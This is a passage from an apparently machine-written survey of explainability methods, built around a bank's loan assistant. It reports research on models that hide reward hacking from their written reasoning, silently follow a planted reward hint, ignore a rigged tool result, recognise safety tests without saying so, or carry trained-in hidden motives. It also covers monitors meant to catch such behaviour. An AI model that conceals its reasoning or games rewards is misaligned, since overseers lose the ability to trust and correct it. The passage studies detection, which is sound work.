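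*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that a removal test is valid only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. If the firm trains its own classifier, it can include comments with masked words in the training data and then choose masking for both the explanation and the test. If the firm buys a classifier, it would have to ask how the vendor trained it.

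*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that score single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. It masks the same number of tokens for each so that longer explanations get no advantage. The firm could use such a test to check whether highlighting "not" and "bad" as a pair describes its classifier better than highlighting them separately.

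## Language models and models with several kinds of input

A large language model returns pages of text rather than a single score like the firm's text classifier. It is a network that repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything before it. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant receives an application form pasted in as text, a scanned payslip and the bank's lending policy. It calls an affordability calculator, reads the result, and writes a letter declining the loan because a monthly income of 2,300 is too low.

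This request fits all three columns of Bodria and colleagues' grid because the form is a table, the payslip is an image and the policy is text. Most methods in the text column, the obvious choice, were built for a classifier with one output. Here the bank must first decide what it wants to explain.

| What to explain | Example | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Why does the letter give the income as 2,300? | A clerk checking the letter |
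| The answer | Why did the assistant decline the loan? | The applicant |
| An action | Why did it send the letter without asking a clerk? | The clerk's manager |
| A general tendency | Does it decline more often when the payslip is in a foreign language? | The risk officer |

The first three are all local explanations, so the usual distinction between local and global doesn't separate them either.

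### Attributing the answer to parts of the prompt

Prompt attribution is feature importance with larger features. The bank splits the prompt into parts, such as the form, the payslip, the policy and the calculator's result. It then removes some of them and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. For an answer *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *a<sub>n</sub>* and a prompt *x*, the quantity to measure is

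$$\log p(a\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

For each altered prompt, the bank runs the original letter through the model again and adds up the log-probabilities of the letter's tokens, so it doesn't need to generate a new letter. Removing one part of the prompt at a time is occlusion, and fitting a linear model to the results of many random removals is LIME.

The result depends on which tokens the bank adds up. Suppose the form gives an income close to the one on the payslip, but only the payslip has the exact figure of 2,300. The probabilities might be:

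| Prompt | Probability of "declined" | Probability of "2,300" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Without the payslip | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Without the lending policy | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Removing the payslip lowers the log-probability of these two words together by 0.18 + 3.86 = 4.04, and removing the policy lowers it by 1.50 + 0 = 1.50, so the payslip looks far more important. For the word "declined" alone, the policy scores 1.50 and the payslip 0.18. A bank that has to give the principal reasons for a refusal should use the scores for "declined" alone, because they explain the decision, while the scores for both words explain the letter's wording.

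Removing an input also works differently with a language model than with a classifier, because a language model can respond to the fact that something is missing. Without a payslip, the assistant might ask for one instead of deciding. The probability of "declined" would then fall because the payslip was missing, regardless of the income it showed. The bank can avoid this by swapping in a payslip with the same layout and a higher income, which turns the test into a counterfactual.

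If the bank rents the model from a vendor that returns only text, it can't compute these probabilities. It can still run each altered prompt many times and count the refusals, but this costs more and gives noisier scores. The same procedure works for an action, because the assistant calls the calculator by writing tokens. Attributing a single letter doesn't reveal a general tendency. To find one, the risk officer would need to translate the payslips in a few hundred applications and compare the refusal rates.

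### The model's own written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the bank may already have something that reads like an explanation. With *r* for the reasoning, the probability of an answer is

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

Written reasoning resembles an intrinsic explanation in that the model generates *r* first and then uses it to produce the answer. But the last factor still contains the prompt *x*, so the payslip can affect the answer in ways that the reasoning leaves out. Much of the network's computation for each token also never appears as text. A clerk who reads the assistant's reasoning therefore sees only part of the calculation, unlike one who follows the branches of a decision tree.

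To test for omissions, researchers add a clue to the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked it for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added to the instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They call this behaviour brittle, so the test shows that such omissions happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

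Google has published figures on how training can make omissions more common. In one training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts in question are known as reward hacks, meaning ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

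| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, when it was growing. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

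Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. In that second run, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes while reasoning. The run was small and no production model came out of it, so the 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon.

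Some models can also shape their reasoning on request. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, outscores all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. Developers found this out late because the benchmark did not exist when the model was released.

Newer models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

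The bank should still read the reasoning, because it can reveal mistakes. If the assistant wrote that it treated the weekly pay on the payslip as monthly pay, the clerk would know what to check first. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks. But if the reasoning doesn't mention the applicant's surname, that is only weak evidence that the surname had no effect. Changing the surname and running the request again is a better test.

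### Features and the graphs that connect them

If the bank has access to the network's internals, it can look for what is missing from the reasoning. For every token, each layer of the network produces activations, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. These can be hard to interpret one neuron at a time. Early work on image networks found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

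The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated ones in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second, smaller model called a sparse autoencoder to separate them. In its basic form, it turns the activations *h* into a long list of features *f* and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

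The matrices *W* and the constants *b* are learned. The last term penalises active features, so most features are zero for any one token. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names it, for example "low income". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that naming features can be difficult and that the features have gaps in coverage that are hard to predict.

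A sparse autoencoder gives a result close to concept attribution, except that a TCAV user supplies the concept, while a sparse autoencoder finds features that someone names afterwards. The data-type grid lists concept attribution only under images, so someone with a language model would not find it.

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. Attribution graphs add these links. Anthropic's researchers introduced them in March 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their research site, as a way to trace the steps a model takes in responding to one prompt. The graph has features as its nodes, and each link is an estimate, computed from gradients, of how much one feature affected another or the output. In its simplest form, the effect of feature *i* on an output *y* is

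$$f_i\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

This is gradient times input, applied to features inside the network instead of to pixels. Like the pixel version, it can underestimate a feature's importance where the output has levelled off.

Such a graph helped to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an audit in which the model had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question, so it had worked out an answer before it called the tool. These features influenced the final answer more strongly than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

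The bank would have the same problem if its assistant called the affordability calculator but did not use the result. Prompt attribution could show that removing the result does not change the decision, but it could not show that the decision was already fixed when the assistant processed the form.

Researchers now disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the famous examples misled the field. Many of them came from InceptionV1, an image network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata traces this to ordinary design problems and weak tools. In that layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons are easy to interpret when the network is given later architectural improvements but keeps the same size and training data. Cammarata extends the claim, as a working hypothesis, to most neurons in language models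 with up to trillions of parameters.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether plain neurons are useful in practice. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the network's running total. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

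If this holds up, the algorithm will change but the explanation will stay the same. The risk officer would still receive a list of named concepts that were active when the assistant wrote "declined", whether they came from an autoencoder or from single neurons. This is a reason to group by explanation type, since a guide that listed only sparse autoencoders would need rewriting.

Another method, the Jacobian lens, returns words instead of features. It uses gradients averaged over many positions in many texts to estimate how activations in a middle layer affect the output, and reads off the concepts those activations represent. Some positions have very noisy gradients, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore group similar activations, compute a separate average for each group, and give little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In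 their tests, the improved lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In the loan example, it might show the word "fraud" as a step halfway through the network, even if neither the model's written reasoning nor the letter contains it.

### Translating activations into text

Features and graphs need a trained reader. A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the language model they want to explain:

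1. Take the activation *h* for one token, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Have the first copy, the verbaliser, write a description *z* of it.
3. Have the second copy, the reconstructor, turn *z* back into an activation *ĥ* without seeing the original.
4. Train both copies to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible.

They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, where *h̄* is the average activation:

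$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Training both copies first on ordinary summaries of text brings the value to between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

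They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. At the end of a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the description included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. Then they added the difference between the two to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

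The main weakness is that the descriptions can contain invented details. For the same poem, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text the model had read. If a description said that the assistant suspected fraud, the bank would have no text to check it against.

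One application is finding out whether a model treats a safety test as a test without saying so. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per conversation and counted a conversation if even one description mentioned a test, so a method that freely invented tests would have flagged many real conversations too.

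In another experiment, an automated auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with these descriptions, but in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing all 200 tokens of the bank's letter would take 60,000 tokens. The bank would do better to describe only a few, such as those just before "declined". It would also need access to the model's internals and a trained verbaliser. Anthropic has released verbalisers for some open models.

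### Which of these approaches have proved workable

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into components, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is one approach that is working. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

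Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring whether the solutions work.

Both teams work for companies that build the models and can examine every activation. As developers, they need to catch misbehaviour across many conversations. A monitor can be useful to them if its warnings lead investigators to the right transcripts, even if some warnings are wrong and an invented detail wastes ten minutes of an investigator's time. The bank's requirement is much stricter because it has to send one applicant a reason that is true of that applicant, and an invented detail could make its letter unlawful.

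### How surveys arrange these methods

Surveys of language models and multimodal models, which combine text with images or other inputs, seldom group explanation methods by data type first. Some divide the methods by training stage, separating models fine-tuned for one task from assistants that follow prompts. Others group them by part of the model, such as neurons, attention or whole layers.

Reviews can also group explanation methods by use. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, compares recent reviews by the question that organises each one. Cai and colleagues, whose review covers language models, ask whether interpretability helps people intervene in a model and improve it. Mangold and colleagues organise their review around design and evaluation with human users. Cai and colleagues' question would be useful to a developer trying to stop the assistant from ignoring its calculator, but the refused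 applicant cannot intervene in the model.

Leaving data type out makes sense technically because a multimodal model typically turns the patches of the payslip and the words of the form into vectors, then processes them together. A sparse autoencoder or a verbaliser works on the resulting activations and needs no separate settings for images and text. Giving each data type its own column would mean listing the same methods three times.

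Zhong goes further and classifies the steps of an explanation instead of the method. The framework has five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, an optional later analysis, and combining the results for a particular reader. It also records the evidence and assumptions behind each claim in the explanation. For the bank's letter, this record could include that the claim about income rests on a test with a replacement payslip, and that nobody examined the network's internals. This is good practice for a procedure with several steps, because a single label would hide most of them. Zhong acknowledges that describing a method this way does not show that its explanation is faithful or that anyone understood it.

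### Where data type and explanation type still help

Data type still matters for prompt attribution, because someone has to decide what counts as one part of the prompt. A part could be a field in the form, a region of the scanned payslip, a sentence in the policy, or the calculator's whole result. Credit is divided among all the parts, so splitting one document into smaller parts can change the importance assigned to another.

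Suppose the form and the payslip both show an income that is too low, and either is enough for the assistant to decline. With two parts, each has a Shapley value of ½. If the bank splits the payslip into two regions, one with gross pay and one with net pay, and each region is also enough by itself, the three parts are interchangeable and each has a value of ⅓. The payslip's total rises from ½ to ⅔ and the form's value falls to ⅓, although the model and the application are the same. A bank that uses several kinds of input should therefore choose the parts before it sees the scores, and use the same division for every applicant.

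Explanation type separates the main options fairly well, at least on paper:

| Option | What the bank receives | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attribution | A score for each part of the prompt | The model's outputs, preferably with probabilities | Scores depend on the parts and on how they are removed |
| Written reasoning | The model's own account | A vendor that shows the reasoning | Omissions |
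| Features and graphs | Named concepts and links between them | The network's internals, and usually a trained autoencoder | Gaps, and names that may not fit |
| Descriptions of activations | Sentences about single tokens | The network's internals and a trained verbaliser | Invented claims |

The separation is weaker once the explanation reaches a reader. Bello and colleagues propose using language models to put technical explanations into plain language for non-experts. The bank could do this with its attribution scores, and the result would be a paragraph in good English, like the assistant's reasoning or a description of its activations. A scheme based on format would label all three "text", but the bank's paragraph may misstate the scores, the assistant's reasoning may omit a reason, and the description may include a made-up one. For these systems, a label for explanation type is useful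 only if it also records where the text came from.

A vendor's customer usually lacks the access needed for the last two options in the table, whatever kinds of input the assistant takes. That leaves prompt attribution and, if the vendor shows it, the written reasoning. The bank can use the reasoning to find possible causes and then test each one by changing the prompt. If the assistant still declines after the bank raises the income on both the form and the payslip, the letter has given the applicant the wrong reason.

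## What tests with users show about data type and explanation type

The bank, the hospital and the comment-screening firm can narrow their options by access, law and computed tests, but an explanation also has to help the person who reads it. The best explanation should differ between tables, images and text if data type matters most, whereas a method that helps people with tables should also help them with text if the algorithm matters most. Testing this requires using the same methods on more than one data type, which few studies do.

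### What people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues compared six methods for explaining convolutional networks' predictions on images, tweets, spoken words and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 4,970 answers from 455 participants. For each question, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and chose the better explanation.

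Five of the methods mark parts of the input. The sixth, ExMatchina, shows the training examples *t* whose activations *A* in the last convolutional layer are most similar to those of the input *x*:

$$\text{example}(x)=\arg\max_{t\in T}\cos\big(A(x),A(t)\big)$$

The table shows how often people chose a method when it was one of the two on offer.

| Method | Images | Text | Audio | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
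| ExMatchina (examples) | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Gradient saliency map | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchors | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

For images, people clearly preferred similar training images to saliency maps. For text, they preferred LIME's coloured words, so their preference changed with the data type. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because the nearest training images usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position, while the nearest tweets could look unrelated. They add that LIME could treat each word in a text as a feature, but on images it depended on how a program divided the picture.

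However, a method's percentage depends on its rivals, because every question has one winner and each column therefore averages 50%. LIME rose from 47.7% on images to 70.4% on text partly because the examples were a much weaker rival on text. It stayed ahead of SHAP and Anchors on both. The study can't help the bank because it left out tables, on the grounds that people usually model them with readable linear models or decision trees.

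Users may have preferred examples partly because of the question they were asked. One NeurIPS reviewer of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) argued that it measured which explanations people agreed with. If a network relies on the sky to recognise an aeroplane, a correct saliency map will highlight the sky and can look wrong, while a row of similar aeroplanes looks right but hides that reliance. Another reviewer asked whether different colours or a sharper overlay would have changed the ratings, and doubted that untrained people should judge explanations of ECGs.

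Medical professionals may want something else. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) used the same ECG dataset and found that they preferred saliency maps to counterfactual traces because the maps fitted the way they read an ECG. Similar examples weren't an option, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it is a better guide for a hospital.

People can also prefer the explanation that helps them less. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold. Example-based explanations made it easier to notice when the AI was wrong, but participants preferred the rule-based ones and trusted them more.

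### What helps people predict a model

An explanation that teaches someone how a model works should make that person better at predicting what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this for the same five methods on tables and text. One model predicted income from tables of census records, and the other rated sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

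They used two tests. The forward test went as follows:

1. The participant studies 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In both tests, the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed by working out the correct answer themselves.

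Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. Without explanations, they predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for text and 71% for tabular data. The next table shows the change in accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins. The last two columns regroup the same responses by test.

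| Method | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

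Only two of the twenty estimates are clearly above zero, one for LIME on tables and one for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one estimate that passes the usual 5% threshold.

The study neither establishes nor rules out that data type changes which method helps. LIME's result is about 10 points better on tables than on text, but if the two groups are independent, the margin on that gap is √(9.6² + 8.8²), or about 13 points, so the true gap could be zero. LIME's lead over Anchors on tables, about 6 points, is also well within the margin.

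The explanation type has to suit the question, as one failure shows. For a positive review, the Anchors explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for the model to rate it positive. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" in the review, the rule no longer applied, and participants had to guess the model's rating.

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. LIME got the highest average rating on both data types, even though it raised accuracy on text by only one percentage point. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal estimate that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tables. A bank therefore could not tell which letter customers had understood by asking which one they found clearest.

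### When two explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models for work in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods at once, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all ignored differences in the scores themselves, because LIME and SHAP scores mean different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down.

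Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Suppose one method explains a refused loan by income (−), missed payments (−) and debt (+), in that order, where the signs show the effect on the approval score. Another gives missed payments (−), income (−) and debt (−). The six measures are then:

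| Measure | What must match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Also its position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | The feature and its sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The overall order | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | The order within each pair of features | 2/3 |

The same two explanations agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Signed rank agreement is the most relevant measure for a letter that must list the principal reasons in order.

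Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues found the same split between coefficients and products on a linear model, so the details of the algorithm predicted this disagreement well.

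That pattern did not fully hold for text. On sentences from news articles, the gradient methods mostly agreed. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words. But for most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same ready-made regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Both results come from the same network and the same photographs, so data type can't explain the difference. Krishna and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how finely the image is divided.

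The number of features also distorts comparisons between tables and text. Two random rankings of *n* features share *k*/*n* of their top *k* on average. For the top five of the seven COMPAS features, that average is 0.71, and the overlap can't fall below 0.6 because any two sets of five must share at least three. For the top 11 words out of an average of 44, it is 0.25. Part of the apparent extra agreement on tables therefore comes from comparing a larger share of the features.

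In a separate online study, 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, said which of two conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the comparisons that included it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method had better theory or a newer paper, and another third were that its explanation matched their intuition. The other common reason, at 23%, was that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

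So practitioners use data type to choose a method, at least as a rule of thumb. The rule makes sense for boosted trees, because gradient-based methods don't work on them. But this model was a neural network, on which all six methods can run, and participants often gave the data type as their only reason. Hase and Bansal's result for LIME on tables gives the rule some support, though they did not test SHAP.

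Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal habits, such as a favourite algorithm or good documentation, and about a third had no way of deciding. Only two proposed measuring a property such as fidelity.

### What the meta-analyses found

In practice, explanations are useful to a loan officer or a doctor if they lead to better decisions. Meta-analyses combine experiments that test this by converting each result to an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point.

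Schemmer and colleagues analysed nine articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 27.

| Meta-analysis | AI advice with explanations, compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | No help | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI advice alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
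| Haag | AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the advice. Explanations add very little on average. In the studies that Haag rated at low risk of bias, they added 0.05, which is not statistically significant.

Schemmer and colleagues also tested data type. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations had an effect of 0.72 on text and 0.01 on tables, a highly significant difference. They left out images because they had too few studies. This looks like the clearest evidence that data type matters, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. If the AI was simply better than people at the text tasks, the same gap would appear without explanations.

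The tasks differed too. Seven of the eight tabular results come from predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and these range from −0.45 to 0.08. The eighth, which used the census data, is 0.78, higher than the average for text. Three of the text results, from spotting toxic comments, are negative, between −0.33 and −0.23. The firm's task therefore looks more like the defendant studies than the other text studies.

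The task can matter a lot even when the explanation method and data type stay the same. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) tested Anchors on two tabular datasets, one about defendants and one from a census. It found that AI predictions tended to help people, but adding explanations did not. In Schemmer and colleagues' breakdown, the explanations had an effect of −0.55 on the defendant data and +0.28 on the census data, compared with AI advice alone.

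The difference between text and tables is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because six of the eight tabular results come from one article and Schemmer and colleagues count each as a separate study. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of people working with AI, groups results by experiment to deal with this problem. Its statistical model comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 370 effects. *AutoAnalysis* also compares people using AI with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. This is a harder test than comparing them with people working without AI, which a person can pass just by copying good advice.

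Haag tested explanation type and found no significant difference between feature importance, counterfactuals and examples. But Haag counts Anchors' rules as counterfactuals, so if only one of the two helped people, the group average would not show it. Haag also left out studies in which people predict a model's output, such as Hase and Bansal's. An explanation type can also help on one task and hurt on another, which would leave its average effect near zero.

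Studies that compare explanation types within one task usually have few participants. Schemmer and colleagues include an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people chose insulin doses. Compared with advice alone, rules had an effect of 0.59 and examples had an effect of 1.36. But each group had only 15 people, and the two intervals overlap widely.

Trust is easier to raise than accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. More trust is useful only if people trust the right answers. Schemmer and colleagues summarise experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

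### An experiment that would separate the two effects

In newer work, tasks and methods still change along with the data. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model help people read the charts and maps that explanation methods produce. The written explanations raised people's sense of understanding in all seven scenarios, by 0.19 to 0.53 points. But five scenarios used tables, one used text and one used an image, and each scenario used only one explanation method, so the study can't separate the effect of data type from that of method.

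A better experiment would present the same facts in different forms. Researchers could invent birds from a list of attributes, such as wing colour and beak length, and show each bird as a table row, a written description or a drawing. In 2020 they would have needed three classifiers, but a current multimodal model can read all three forms, so they could use one model and keep only the birds it classifies the same way in every form.

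Each participant would see one data type and one of five conditions: LIME scores, KernelSHAP scores, a counterfactual, similar examples, or the model's outputs alone. If LIME and KernelSHAP scores appear in identical charts, any difference between them comes from the algorithm. Whether an advantage carries over from tables to text is then a difference between two differences in accuracy *a*:

$$D=\big(a_{\text{LIME, text}}-a_{\text{examples, text}}\big)-\big(a_{\text{LIME, table}}-a_{\text{examples, table}}\big)$$

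If *D* is close to zero, LIME's advantage over examples is the same for both data types. A large *D* would mean that the choice between LIME and examples should depend on the data type.

Such a study would have to be much larger than Hase and Bansal's, which had about four people per condition and margins of error of about 9 points. *D* combines four conditions, so its margin would be about 18 points. Cutting that to 5 points would require about 13 times as many people, or roughly 50 per condition and 780 in total.

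Participants should predict the model's output for altered birds, try to spot its mistakes, and say which explanation they prefer, so that researchers can compare preference with performance. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) similarly combined opinions, performance and computed metrics in a study of 166 people, but tested only saliency maps. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included an "oracle" saliency map as well as maps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. An ideal explanation of this kind would be a useful sixth condition, because if even that doesn't help people, the problem is the task or the presentation, and a better explanation method won't fix it.

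The result would still apply most directly to models that sort things into classes. The studies by Jeyakumar and colleagues and by Hase and Bansal used small networks with a handful of possible outputs. The bank's assistant writes a whole letter, and an applicant may find its fluent explanation of the refusal convincing even when it is wrong. To cover that case, the researchers would need to add a condition that shows the model's own written reasoning, and include some birds for which that reasoning omits the attribute that decided the answer.

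## Building a tool or index that suggests a method

Developers of explanation software have to put every method in some menu or folder before anyone runs that experiment, and where they put it affects whether the bank or the hospital finds it.

### How existing libraries arrange their methods

OmniXAI, a Python library from the software company Salesforce, groups explanation methods first by data type. *Welcome to OmniXAI’s documentation!* recommends one main class each for tables, images, text and time series. The bank would choose the class for tables, pass in its model and some training data, and list the methods it wants, such as LIME, SHAP or the counterfactual method MACE. A programmer adding a method to the library also picks the data type first, then classifies the method as model-agnostic, model-specific or counterfactual. These categories overlap, because a counterfactual method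 can also be model-agnostic.

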